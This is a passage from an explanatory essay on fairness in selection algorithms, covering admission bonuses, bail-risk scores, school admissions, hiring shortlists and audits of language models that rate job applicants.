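Suppose a training programme has places for half of all applicants, the two groups are the same size, and a place is worth 1 to a disadvantaged person and 3 to an advantaged one. If the policymaker fills every place by admitting three-quarters of the disadvantaged and one-quarter of the advantaged, both groups gain an average of 0.75. Leaving every place empty would also make the groups' gains equal, but at zero, which is worse for both groups, so the policymaker should fill all the places.

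A policymaker can't always close the gap between the groups' average gains. If there are places for 90 per cent of applicants, the fairest undominated policy admits all of the disadvantaged and 80 per cent of the advantaged. The disadvantaged then gain 1 on average and the advantaged 2.4. Equal gains would require leaving places empty. Viviano and Bradic would accept the gap, on the principle of "first do no harm", which they think suits health and welfare programmes, but a policymaker who cares about relative position might not accept it.

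The fairness measure still matters a great deal. If the policymaker minimises the absolute gap in the smaller programme, both groups end up at 0.75. Viviano and Bradic also discuss a measure that subtracts the disadvantaged group's gain from the advantaged group's. A policymaker minimising that difference would give every place to the disadvantaged group, because the difference keeps falling after the two gains are equal.

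The method also needs data from an experiment, or from past decisions that depended only on what is in the file. A prejudiced manager's hiring records would not qualify, because his interviews also influenced his decisions.

### What employers infer from easier admission

Unlike the benefits discussed so far, the benefit of a college place may depend on how the group was admitted, because a degree's value depends partly on what employers think of it. In Kannan and colleagues' model of college recruitment, lowering the admission bar for a group lowers the employer's estimate of its graduates at any given grade.

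Suppose ability in both groups averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the entrance exam and the grades each measure it with an error whose standard deviation is also 1. The college requires an exam score of 1 from one group and 0 from the other. By Kannan and colleagues' formula, a graduate with a grade of 1 has an expected ability of 0.94 if she needed the higher exam score and 0.73 if she needed the lower one. The second graduate would need a grade of about 1.5 to have the same expected ability as the first.

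The employer can reason this way only if it knows which group the graduate belongs to and what bar the college set for that group. It must also be unable to see her exam score, because the bar adds no information once the score is known. If it could not tell the groups apart, it would lower its estimate of all the college's graduates, and the advantaged group would share the harm.

The argument also relies on assumptions that Kannan and colleagues state explicitly. One is that the exam is unbiased. If it took a point off everyone in the favoured group, a bar of 0 for them would be as demanding as a bar of 1 for the others, and a well-informed employer would have no reason to discount their degrees. They also assume that students gain nothing from the education itself, and that employers care only about expected ability and not about having a diverse workforce.

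If the groups' abilities differ, returning to a single admission bar might not end the discount. Kannan and colleagues prove that if employers also vary in how much ability they require and the college reports grades, at least some employers will take group into account, whatever bars the college sets. If there is only one employer and the college knows its standard, the college can set a bar for each group so that the employer requires the same grade from both.

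A very selective college can also set the same high admission bar for every group and withhold grades. Employers then hire every graduate, whatever their group. Kannan and colleagues note that several top business schools withhold grades. The policy wouldn't work for a college that has to admit weaker students, because employers wouldn't want to hire all of its graduates.

### Who gains within the group

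A group's average can rise while many of its members gain nothing. When a bank or college lowers its cut-off, it benefits people just below the old one. Members with the highest scores would have been accepted anyway, and those with the lowest are still rejected. In the table of lending rates, moving from 20 to 40 per cent helps only some people in the second band. Out of every 20 people in that band, 14 repay and gain 75 points, while 6 default and lose 150.

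Critics of affirmative action often object that it mostly helps the better-off members of a disadvantaged group. In the models, this could happen if family income raises test scores. People just below a cut-off would then tend to be richer than those far below it, and a slightly lower cut-off would admit only the people just below the old one.

| | Score | With 5 points for the group | With 10 points for its poorer members |
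|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, well-off | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Advantaged, poor | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Disadvantaged, well-off | 68 | 73 | 68 |
| Disadvantaged, poor | 64 | 64 + 5 = 69 | 74 |

Without a bonus, both places go to the advantaged group. A bonus for the whole disadvantaged group gives the second place to its well-off member and displaces a poor applicant from the advantaged group. A larger bonus for only the disadvantaged group's poorer members gives that place to the applicant who scored 64. Both bonuses displace the same person, because a lower cut-off for one group displaces whoever was last in from the other.

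Whether the narrower bonus is better depends on its purpose. If the aim is to correct a bias that affected everyone in the group equally, the flat bonus is right and the objection does not apply, because the well-off applicant's score was also too low. If the aim is to help people who have had few opportunities, group membership alone identifies them only crudely. Rolf and colleagues' welfare scores could reflect this, because a designer can give different scores to members of the same group.

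Whether favouring a group helps its members also depends on what the firm is handing out. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any given lending rate, choosing the highest scorers is best for both the group and the bank, provided that people with higher scores gain more from a loan. Passing over the second band to lend to the poorest would then make the poorest worse off. With tutoring or an operation, the people in the worst position may gain the most, so choosing the highest scorers could be the wrong way to help the group.

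The employer's discount also hurts some students more than others. Students admitted only because of the lower bar have a degree they would not otherwise have had, even if employers value it less. Those who would have cleared the higher bar gain nothing from the policy and still face the discount. They could avoid it by showing employers their exam scores, if employers trust the exam.

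## Tests on historical records

Researchers have tested these ideas on records of police searches, bail hearings, admissions and job applications. They train a scoring algorithm on past cases and calculate whom it would have picked. One study estimates the missing outcomes of rejected people from the data, and the others mostly rely on assumptions.

### Police searches in New York

Rambachan and Roth used records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police stopped people on the street, questioned them and sometimes searched them. Between 2008 and 2013, officers recorded over 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches. The records include each person's race, age, sex and build, the time and place, and the officer's reason for the stop, such as a suspicious object. For searches, they show whether the officer found contraband. Rambachan and Roth kept only the searches of white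 and Black people.

The theory requires information that officers had and programmers lack, so Rambachan and Roth left the officers' stated reasons out of the final scores. They split the searches at random into two parts. On the first part, they fitted a model that estimated each person's chance of carrying contraband from all the information, including the reasons. On the second part, they simulated a prejudiced officer by setting a lower threshold for Black people than for white people and treating anyone below their group's threshold as not searched. With thresholds of 0.05 and 0.15, for example, a Black person with a chance of 0.08 would stay in the searched data, while a white person with the same chance would drop out.

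Rambachan and Roth varied the two bars so that half the people always counted as searched, while the Black share of those searches ranged from 80 to 95 per cent. At each level they trained an outcome model, a decision model, and a model that treated unsearched people as carrying nothing, and measured how many Black people each model placed in the riskier half. As the simulated prejudice increased, that number fell under the outcome model and rose under the other two, as the theorems predict.

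The theorems describe ideal predictions from unlimited data. The simulation shows that the effect can also occur with an ordinary statistical method and a finite sample, but not how common it is. Rambachan and Roth added the prejudice themselves, in exactly the form that the theory assumes. Their simulated officer ranked people by a fitted model, whereas real officers may be careless or rely on stereotypes. Real officers had also chosen everyone in the data for a search, so the data still reflect any prejudice they had, in addition to the simulated prejudice. Rambachan and Roth did not report how accurate the three scores were, so their results don't show how much accuracy is lost when the bias reverses.

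### Bail hearings and the defendants nobody released

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, found a way to estimate outcomes missing from historical records. The figures come from their 2024 working paper, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*. They studied 567,687 New York bail cases from November 2008 to November 2013, in which 265 judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. The outcome is misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Judges released 76 per cent of white defendants and 69 per cent of Black defendants, and it is unknown whether the rest would have committed misconduct if released.

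New York's courts assign judges by rota, so judges who work the same shift in the same courtroom, on the same day of the week and in the same month, see similar defendants on average. But some release far more people than others, and the most lenient release over 85 per cent. Suppose the misconduct rate among released defendants is 28 per cent for judges who release 70 per cent of defendants, 30 per cent for those who release 80 per cent, and 32 per cent for those who release 90 per cent. If this trend continued, the rate would be 34 per cent for a judge who released everyone. This is an estimate of the misconduct rate among all defendants, including those whom no judge released.

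Arnold and colleagues repeated this extrapolation to estimate the average of misconduct combined with race, and of misconduct combined with each fact in the file. A linear formula can be calculated from these averages alone, so they did not have to guess what each detained person would have done.

The researchers began with a conventional score, an outcome model trained on released defendants using 12 facts other than race. To measure discrimination, they compared the average scores of Black and white defendants with the same misconduct outcome, observed or potential. Black defendants scored 2.5 percentage points higher, a difference of about 8 per cent.

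The gap comes from the inputs. For instance, 33 per cent of Black defendants and 24 per cent of white defendants had a previous felony conviction. Suppose that a difference of 8 points remains when comparing people with the same outcome, and that the formula adds 0.1 to the score for a conviction. That input then contributes 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.008, or 0.8 points, to the gap. In general,

gap = Σ Γ*ₖ* β*ₖ*

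where Γ*ₖ* is the remaining racial difference in input *k* and β*ₖ* is its weight. Arnold and colleagues remove the gap by subtracting Γ*ₖ* from every Black defendant's value for that input before training. In the example, a Black defendant with a conviction would have 0.92 in that column instead of 1, and one without would have −0.08 instead of 0.

| Score | Racial gap, same outcome | Average squared error |
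|---|---|---|
| Conventional outcome model | 2.5 points | 0.24 |
| Selection-corrected predictor | 2.7 points | About 12.5% lower |
| Selection-corrected predictor with adjusted inputs | 0 | 12.1% lower |

All three are weak predictors. A score of 0.5 for everyone would have an average squared error of 0.25.

It was possible to improve both accuracy and fairness because the conventional score minimises error among released defendants, while courts would use it on all defendants. Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch". People often argue that making a score fairer must make it less accurate, since a trainer who may choose any formula can always do at least as well as one who must rule some out. That argument holds if the trainer minimises error among the people on whom the score will be used.

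Correcting for selection produced all of the accuracy gain but barely changed the racial gap. Adjusting the inputs then closed the gap and raised the squared error by about half a per cent. A court that had already corrected for selection would therefore still lose a very small amount of accuracy by making its scores fairer.

The bail records also allow a rough check for bias reversal. If judges had held Black defendants to a stricter standard, the outcome model would have underestimated their risk, and correcting for selection should have widened the gap. The gap rose from 2.5 to 2.7 points, but the corrected figure has a standard error of 1.0, so there is no clear sign of a large reversal. The check is weak because the corrected gap is 2.1 points if Arnold and colleagues extrapolate along a straight line and 4.2 if they use a quadratic curve. The score also left out race, which would spread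 any reversal across both groups.

Arnold and colleagues' definition of discrimination is also open to dispute, because even correct scores can produce a gap of this kind. Suppose half of one group has a true risk of 0.2 and half has 0.4, while everyone in another group has 0.2. Among people who commit no misconduct, correct scores average 0.29 in the first group and 0.20 in the second. Closing that gap would mean understating some people's risk or overstating others'. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm will generally remain biased under at least one other definition. The misconduct outcome may also contain label bias, because it includes arrests.

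### Should an admissions score use race?

The conventional bail score left out race and still produced a racial gap. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue that hiding race from an algorithm is misguided and may do harm. In their view, a college that cares about fairness should change how it uses a prediction, for instance by setting different cut-offs for different groups, but not the prediction itself. Their admissions example shows that including variables such as race can increase both equity and efficiency.

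This can happen when the same facts mean different things in different groups. Suppose that advantaged applicants with good test results have a 0.8 chance of doing well and those with good school grades have a 0.6 chance, while for disadvantaged applicants the figures are reversed. If three-quarters of the applicants with each strength are advantaged, a group-blind score is 0.75 for good test results and 0.65 for good grades. Using that score, a college that wanted to admit one more disadvantaged applicant would pick someone with good test results, whose true chance is 0.6. With a group-aware score, it would pick someone with good grades, whose chance is 0.8.

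Arnold and colleagues found a similar error whether they adjusted the inputs or left the prediction alone and subtracted the average gap from Black defendants' scores. Subtracting the gap has the same effect as a separate cut-off, so their results are compatible with this advice, even though adjusting the inputs may seem to conflict with it.

The argument for including race is weaker if past selection has distorted the data. In the original worked example, the group-aware outcome model scored the two groups at 0.7 and 0.6, and the group-blind model scored everyone at 0.63, but the true chance was 0.5 for both groups. The average squared error was 0.025 for the group-aware model and 0.018 for the group-blind one, so including the group made the predictions worse. A college that interviews applicants would have to correct for selection before relying on the advice to leave the prediction alone.

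### Bonuses for engineering applicants in Chile

A Chilean engineering school admits students by a formula based on test results and school grades, which avoids the problem of interviews. In *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection*, Mathioudakis and three co-authors used data on about 3,500 people who applied there in 2017, and the first-year university grades of about 3,000 students admitted between 2010 and 2014.

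They worked out which weights best predicted those first-year grades. The best weights were 48 per cent for school grades and 24 per cent for mathematics, whereas the school's own formula used 30 and 45 per cent. They then compared three ways of admitting more disadvantaged applicants, which were bonuses, quotas, and changing the weights on the tests without using group membership. This last method differs from the reweighting of training records described earlier. They proved that for every bonus there is a quota that admits the same people, so the useful comparison was between bonuses and new weights.

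Bonuses worked better for income and type of school. They nearly equalised admission rates and lowered predicted first-year grades only slightly. The best bonuses were 30 points for applicants with below-median incomes and 35 for those from state schools. For women, whose scores were closer to men's, the best bonus was 9.4 points and the choice of method mattered less. When the policy covered all three characteristics at once, the bonuses were 16 points for income, 26 for school type and 7 for gender. A woman from a poorer family and a state school would get all 49 points. That is nearly half the gap between the top applicant, who had about 833 points, and the last one admitted, who had between 722 and 733.

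Mathioudakis and colleagues argue that admitted students' grades can be used to predict how others would have done, because admission depended only on recorded scores. Their argument is much more plausible here than it would be for a firm that interviews applicants. But few admitted students had scores well below the old cut-off, so predictions for applicants that far below it depend on the straight-line relationship between scores and grades continuing at lower scores.

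A more serious limitation is that the formula predicts the same university grades for rich and poor applicants with the same scores. Anyone admitted because of a bonus therefore has lower predicted grades than the person they replace, so the method can only find a fall in average grades. If poorer students do better at university than their scores suggest, the real fall is smaller, and a bonus might even raise average grades. Mathioudakis and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Linda Wightman of nearly 25,000 American law students as an example of admission scores understating a group's prospects. The racial difference in students' chances of passing the bar exam was too small to justify the large gap in admission rates. The Chilean university's records include sex and type of school, so researchers could test whether scores there also understate some groups' prospects.

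### What if part of a score gap is real?

Faenza, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing the Filtering Effect in Public School Admissions*, assume the opposite, that the whole gap between two groups is bias. They studied New York's eight specialised high schools, which by law admit pupils solely on their entrance test scores. Each year 29,000 pupils take the test and about 5,000 are admitted. In 2016–17, pupils whom the city classed as disadvantaged, mostly on economic grounds, scored lower than others. Either dividing their scores by 0.88 or adding 49 points made the two distributions nearly match. Faenza and colleagues treat the adjusted score as a pupil's true potential because they assume that innate ability does not differ between economic groups.

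The match cannot show that the gap is bias rather than a real difference in preparation. Even if the gap were all bias, the estimate of its size would depend on how closely the distributions must match and how the match is measured. Under another standard measure of fit, the best adjustment is 37 points instead of 49.

Suppose the cut-off is 475, roughly the lowest score that won a place, and only half of the 49 points is bias. A disadvantaged pupil who scored 440 would then deserve 464.5, which is below the cut-off, but adding the full 49 points would give her 489 and a place. If the cut-off stayed at 475, adding the full 49 points would wrongly admit every disadvantaged pupil who scored between 426 and about 450.

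Whether the gap is "real" also depends on what the test is for. A pupil from a weak middle school might have excelled with better teaching but still be behind at 14. The test would then understate her potential but correctly measure her preparation. If the high school cannot help her catch up, extra points could put her in classes she cannot follow.

This is one reason Faenza and colleagues propose giving some disadvantaged pupils vouchers for tutoring or other support before the test, rather than changing their scores. They assume this support would bring those pupils up to their potential. A mistake about the size of the bias does less harm with tutoring than with a bonus. If tutoring closed only part of the gap, some pupils would still miss the cut-off and the city would have wasted some money, but no school would admit a pupil on points they had not earned.

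To decide who should get vouchers, Faenza and colleagues simulated school assignments using pupils' real scores and preferences, and measured how far the bias pushed pupils down their own lists of preferred schools. With vouchers for 10 per cent of pupils, the best group to target had estimated potentials between 527 and 543. Multiplied by 0.88, these correspond to actual scores of roughly 464 to 478, close to the cut-off. The strongest disadvantaged pupils would get into a good school without a voucher. But aiming vouchers just below them gives some of them a reason to do worse on purpose, so the researchers also designed lotteries that reduce this incentive.

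They tested how much the form of the bias matters, trying alternatives such as a fixed number of points or a random amount for each pupil. With the small budget, targeting based on their simple model did almost as well as the best possible targeting. But the two groups had the same distribution of potential in every version, so none of these tests covers a score gap that partly reflects a difference in potential.

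Comparing the later high-school results of disadvantaged and other pupils who had the same score would help here. Because the schools admit on the score alone, the comparison would avoid the distortion that a manager's interviews cause.

### Why a balanced shortlist may not produce balanced hires

A hiring program often chooses only whom a manager will interview, so favouring a group at that stage may achieve less than the designer expects. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, examined this using records of 799,108 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight American technology firms. A typical job had 233 applicants, of whom about 36 passed the initial screening, 7 passed the first interview and 2 got an offer.

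One simulation applied a rule that half of every shortlist must be women. Across jobs where women were a minority of applicants, they made up 31 per cent of applicants, 50 per cent of the shortlist and 41 per cent of hires. In engineering and technical jobs, the figures were 23, 50 and 36 per cent.

The simulation assumes that managers have no bias against women. The fall from 50 to 41 per cent happens because their rankings of applicants partly match the program's. Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply and the program shortlists ten of each. It takes the top seventh of the men and the top third of the women. If the manager ranks people exactly as the program did, she will hire the same few people as she would have without the rule, and about 30 per cent of them will be women. If her ranking is unrelated to the program's, the ten women are as likely to be hired as the ten men, and half of her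 hires will be women.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated the correlation between the two rankings at 0.43 on average. It was 0.49 in finance and accounting jobs and 0.35 in legal and public relations jobs, perhaps because technical skills are easier to judge from a résumé. Another drawback of a decision model is that training it to predict managers' choices will make the two rankings more alike, so the managers will undo more of the balance in the shortlist.

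If two screening programs predict job performance equally well, the firm should generally prefer the one that agrees less with its managers, because it adds more information to their judgments. Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose a program that looks for candidates managers would probably overlook but who are still competitive by the managers' own criteria. In simulations, this significantly increased the share of women among hires without substantially reducing quality.

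These figures come from a simulation, since none of the firms tried the rule. Parasurama and Ipeirotis inferred both rankings from résumés and job descriptions, whereas managers also meet the candidates. Real managers may therefore agree with the program less than estimated, which would make a balanced shortlist more effective than the simulation suggests. Prejudice against women among managers would make it less effective. The simulation counts everyone who passes the first interview as a hire, assuming that later rounds don't change the gender balance. The records also lack job performance, so the claim about quality relies on estimates of what managers would think.

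### Changing the inputs instead of adding a preference

Isley and colleagues tried to prevent a model from learning bias. In the admissions experiment described earlier, they added bias against women to officers' scores and trained models on the altered scores. The models used text embeddings, which turn a document into a long list of numbers with no obvious individual meaning.

The embeddings contained about 1,000 numbers per application. Given these numbers for a random man and a random woman, a model could correctly identify which was which 99.6 per cent of the time. After Isley and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other signs of sex from the documents, a model could still do this 81 per cent of the time.

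They also measured what would happen if someone rewrote a woman's application to look like a man's. When the added bias was *b* points in favour of men and *b* points against women, they calculated that the predicted score would rise by

−0.67 + 2*b* × 0.912

on average, where 0.912 measures how strongly the rewriting changes the apparent sex of the applicant. With *b* at its maximum of 2.5, this is about 3.9 points on a scale from 4 to 20.

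The −0.67 means the model favoured women before Isley and colleagues added any bias. They think this happened because the embeddings missed some relevant information about past academic performance, and the model used sex as a substitute for it. They suggest Amazon's recruiting tool might have marked down the word "women's" for a similar reason, not necessarily because past recruiters were prejudiced.

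Their alternative, rubric embeddings, uses 396 measures that admissions officers consider relevant. Of these, 335 concern academic records, 39 letters of recommendation, 14 essays and 8 work history. A language model rates each application on every measure, and an ordinary statistical model then learns from the biased scores how much weight to give each one. The statistical model does not use sex or give women a bonus. None of the measures is an explicit sign of sex, so the model has little from which to learn the prejudice.

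When Isley and colleagues admitted the top 20 per cent under each model, the rubric model produced the most balanced class and the highest average true score at every level of added bias. Redacting the documents did worse, as did averaging the predictions for male and female versions of each application. Averaging removed the model's tilt towards women, but that tilt made up for missing information, so removing it penalised women unfairly.

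The models with more information predicted the biased scores better and the true scores worse. A university that checked accuracy only against its own biased records would therefore choose the wrong model. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains why leaving out inputs can help in such cases.

The test favours the rubric in some ways. Isley and colleagues built the rubric with the same admissions staff whose scores they treated as the truth, so it contains most of what those staff look for. The added bias also depended only on an applicant's sex, whereas real evaluators might undervalue particular things that women do more often. If they gave too little credit for public service, for example, the model would learn to do the same, and the rubric would not prevent this. The rubric also took a lot of work with admissions officers to write.

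### How large the accuracy cost is

The studies that measure a cost mostly find a small one, and some find a gain.

| Study | Adjustment | Measure of accuracy | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues | Inputs adjusted for race | Estimated error for all defendants | About 0.5% worse than the corrected score, 12.1% better than the conventional one |
| Mathioudakis and colleagues | Bonus points | Predicted first-year grades | Little loss |
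| Parasurama and Ipeirotis | Balanced shortlist of people managers might overlook | Estimated quality of hires | No substantial loss |
| Isley and colleagues | Rubric in place of text embeddings | Officers' scores before the added bias | Gain |

One likely reason performance falls only slightly is that moderate adjustments mostly replace people just above a cut-off with people just below it. These two groups differ little in predicted performance, and the predictions are imprecise. A bonus that reached much further down the list would probably reduce performance more.

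The results differ partly because the studies compare their methods with different scores. Arnold and colleagues find a gain over the score that courts might otherwise use and a small loss against the best score they could build. The studies also differ in what they accept as the truth. The Chilean calculation assumes that test scores are equally informative for every group, which rules out a gain. Isley and colleagues added bias to the labels themselves, so a method that discounts that bias has a good chance of improving accuracy. A university with real records would have to find out which of these situations it was in.

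None of these studies measures the loss that Jin predicts for a firm that relies on an outcome model trained on a very prejudiced manager's hires. The bail study comes closest, because it estimates outcomes for people whom the decision-makers rejected. In that study, ignoring selection reduced accuracy far more than closing the racial gap did.

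## Audits of language models that rate job applicants

Some employers now use general-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to read and rate applications. The developer first trains each model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Neither stage uses the employer's own records, so researchers look for bias in the model's answers.

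Audits of language models usually copy an experiment on human employers. In 2004 the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that fictitious applicants with White-sounding names got 50 per cent more callbacks than equally qualified ones with Black-sounding names. In a paired-résumé audit, the model rates two applications that are identical except for a name that signals race or sex, so any consistent gap in the ratings must come from the name.

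### Fourteen models compared

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, audited fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real US adverts for entry-level jobs and made four Black–White pairs of applicants for each, giving 24,024 pairs per model. Each model read one application at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering the applicant a phone interview. Thirteen of the models also judged 48,048 male–female pairs.

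Only pairs with different answers affect the result. If *b* pairs favour the White-named applicant and *c* favour the Black-named one, the gap is (*b* − *c*)/24,024. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain it:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

Chance alone would produce a χ² value above 3.84 less than 5 per cent of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, *b* was 1,460 and *c* was 2,183. The gap of 3.01 percentage points favours Black names, and χ² is about 143. For GPT-5.4-mini, the counts were 871 and 904, so χ² is 0.6.

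| Model | Year | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | Not significant | 5.80 for women |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women |
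| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | Not significant | Not significant |

Nine of the thirteen models from 2024 or later significantly favoured Black names, and the other four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine had gaps of 0.4 points or less, which are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Ten of the twelve later models in the sex comparison favoured women, and none significantly favoured men.

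The gaps match the counts of pairs, but the results for GPT-oss-120b look odd. Its answer was yes for 13 per cent of applicants in the race test and 45 per cent in the sex test, although the prompt was the same. Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference.

More seriously, only one model dates from before 2024, so the claim that bias changed direction between generations rests on GPT-3.5-turbo. Other researchers have had different results with GPT-3.5.

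### Results that disagree

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. They drew experience, education, skills and names at random instead of using exact pairs, so the gender and racial groups were equally qualified on average.

| Group | Score compared with White men | Chance of scoring 80 or more, compared with White men |
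|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 points |

GPT-3.5 favoured women when it gave scores and men when it answered yes or no. This may be because it said yes to 91 per cent of applicants in the first audit, so a name could affect the answer only for the weakest, whereas about 35 per cent of the résumés here scored 80 or more. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* notes that two teams tested the same version of GPT-3.5 on résumés, and one found extensive gender and racial bias while the other found none. The evidence that the bias changed direction in 2024 is therefore weak, but there is much better evidence that recent models often favour women.

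Black applicants as a whole scored only 0.07 points below White applicants, because Black women's higher scores nearly cancelled out Black men's lower ones. In *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), An and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and four newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all favoured women, and that most scored Black men below White men. Gao and colleagues give one race gap for both sexes together, so a similar penalty for Black men could exist without being visible in their figures.

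Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found a strong preference for White names in another kind of system, models that use text embeddings to match résumés to jobs. According to the University of Washington, the models favoured White-associated names 85 per cent of the time and female-associated names 11 per cent of the time. They never favoured Black men's names over White men's. These models rank résumés without writing answers, so training a chatbot to give unprejudiced answers may not change their rankings.

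*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found little or no bias based on applicants' names, including Indian surnames associated with particular castes.

### How the question changes the answer

Roy and colleagues also compared six ways of asking the models for a judgement. Numerical scores generally reflected real differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. When the models compared two candidates directly, the order of the résumés affected which one they chose.

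This order effect can be far larger than the effect of a name. *Fragile preferences* reports that GPT-4o-mini chose the woman in 54.8 per cent of comparisons between a man and a woman, but chose whoever was in the position it favoured in 92.8 per cent. An audit that always put the woman first could therefore find a large bias for or against her that was due to the order rather than her sex.

Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRE*, got different results from scoring and ranking. GPT-4o-mini gave Black and White versions of résumés almost equal average scores, 4.42 and 4.39. When it ranked five résumés at a time, with first being best, Black applicants had an average rank of 1.7 and White applicants 3.2. The ranked applicants did not have identical qualifications, which may explain part of that difference.

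The type of job has a less consistent effect. In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, most of all in healthcare. But An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women both in jobs with many female workers and in jobs with few.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, changed the job advert instead of the applicant. They had six small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. They gave the models the candidate's race but no information about qualifications.

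| Advert | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcomes under-represented groups | 7.16 | 8.45 | 8.38 | 8.26 |
| Stresses cultural fit and polish | 6.16 | 6.25 | 6.41 | 6.69 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi call the pattern in the first row "prosocial overcorrection" and say the second kind of advert penalises non-White candidates. But White candidates have the lowest average in both rows, so the second kind of advert mostly removed an advantage that non-White candidates had. Mistral was an exception, rating non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones for the second kind of advert.

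The wording of adverts had a similar effect on the scores of men and women. Men averaged higher scores than women (6.85 against 6.72) for adverts with words such as "competitive" and "decisive", but women averaged higher scores than men (7.53 against 7.11) for adverts with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive".

These ratings may not measure hiring bias. A model might recommend a welcoming employer to a Black candidate because that is good advice for her, without judging her a better applicant.

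### Telling the model to ignore the name

An employer could try telling the model to disregard sex. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues tested this in Japanese in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026). They gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under twelve male and twelve female names. On a 1-to-10 scale, the female versions scored 0.16 points higher on average. The gap was clearest for GPT-4o and not statistically significant for Llama 3.3 70B.

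Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and sex reduced the average gap only to 0.14, a change that could easily be due to chance. Llama's gap grew slightly and became statistically significant. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording, so a different instruction might work better.

Deleting the name inevitably removed nearly the whole gap, because the male and female versions were then the same text. Real applications contain other clues to sex, as Isley and colleagues found after removing names and pronouns from admissions files. When a placeholder replaced the name, GPT-4o refused to rate 42 per cent of the applications.

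The identical versions also show how much scores vary by chance. The researchers had set the models to give nearly the same answer each time, yet the two scores differed in 17 per cent of pairs. An employer who tried only a few pairs could mistake this variation for bias.

### What causes the gap

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found 22 gender biases, all favouring women, and 21 racial biases, all favouring minorities, across hiring and other tasks. The leading explanation, which both papers treat as a hypothesis, is that developers overcorrected when they tried to remove prejudice. *Biases in the Blind Spot* suggests that one clean test would be to compare a base model with its post-trained version, with the rest of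 their training data identical.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, made a comparison of this kind with ten pairs of models. They stated each candidate's sex, race and disability outright instead of using names. The changes they report imply roughly these differences in how often the models selected candidates:

| Comparison | Base models | Post-trained models |
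|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 3% more | 13% more |
| Black compared with White candidates | 2% more | 10% more |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled candidates | 3% fewer | 8% fewer |

This is the best evidence that post-training enlarges the gaps, but it does not isolate the effect of safety training, because post-training also teaches models to do the task. The base models hardly responded to qualifications. Post-training raised the weight on each qualification by 235 to 352 per cent, and the advantages for women and Black candidates by 396 and 413 per cent respectively. Much of the growth in these advantages may therefore come from the models starting to use the information they are given.

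Wang and colleagues also examined the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample with fully open training data. Examples with arguments for a group's equal standing covered disability 34 per cent less often than gender and 40 per cent less often than race. This fits the idea that safety examples helped women and Black candidates but not disabled ones, though it is only a correlation across three groups in one model family.

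The effect looks weaker when applicants' names are the only clue to race and sex. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) also compared ten base models with their post-trained versions. The shift towards Black and female applicants was small on average and varied between models. The change was clearer for older applicants, whom post-trained models were 3.6 per cent less likely to call back.

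*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examined the stages of post-training separately, using stories about workers instead of job applications. After a model had learned from example answers, its odds of making a worker of unspecified gender a woman were 2.31 times the base model's. The odds rose to 2.77 times the base model's after training on preferred answers, and to 3.14 times after training that rewards answers a program can check. Most of the shift came at the first stage. The final stage usually involves tasks such as mathematics, so a preference can apparently grow without any training on fairness.

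The original training text may also contribute, since the base models already slightly favoured women and Black candidates. Prompt wording can change the size of a gap and sometimes its direction, but it is unlikely to be the whole cause. An and colleagues got similar results with only a job title and with a full advert, whether or not the advert included an equal-opportunity statement.

None of these studies shows that developers intended their models to favour women or Black applicants. Training a model to avoid prejudice is different from telling it to add points for a group. The larger penalties for disabled and older applicants also make it less likely that developers had a general plan to help disadvantaged people. Evidence of intent would have to come from developers' instructions or internal documents, which these audits did not examine.

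### Why this is not reversal through selective labels

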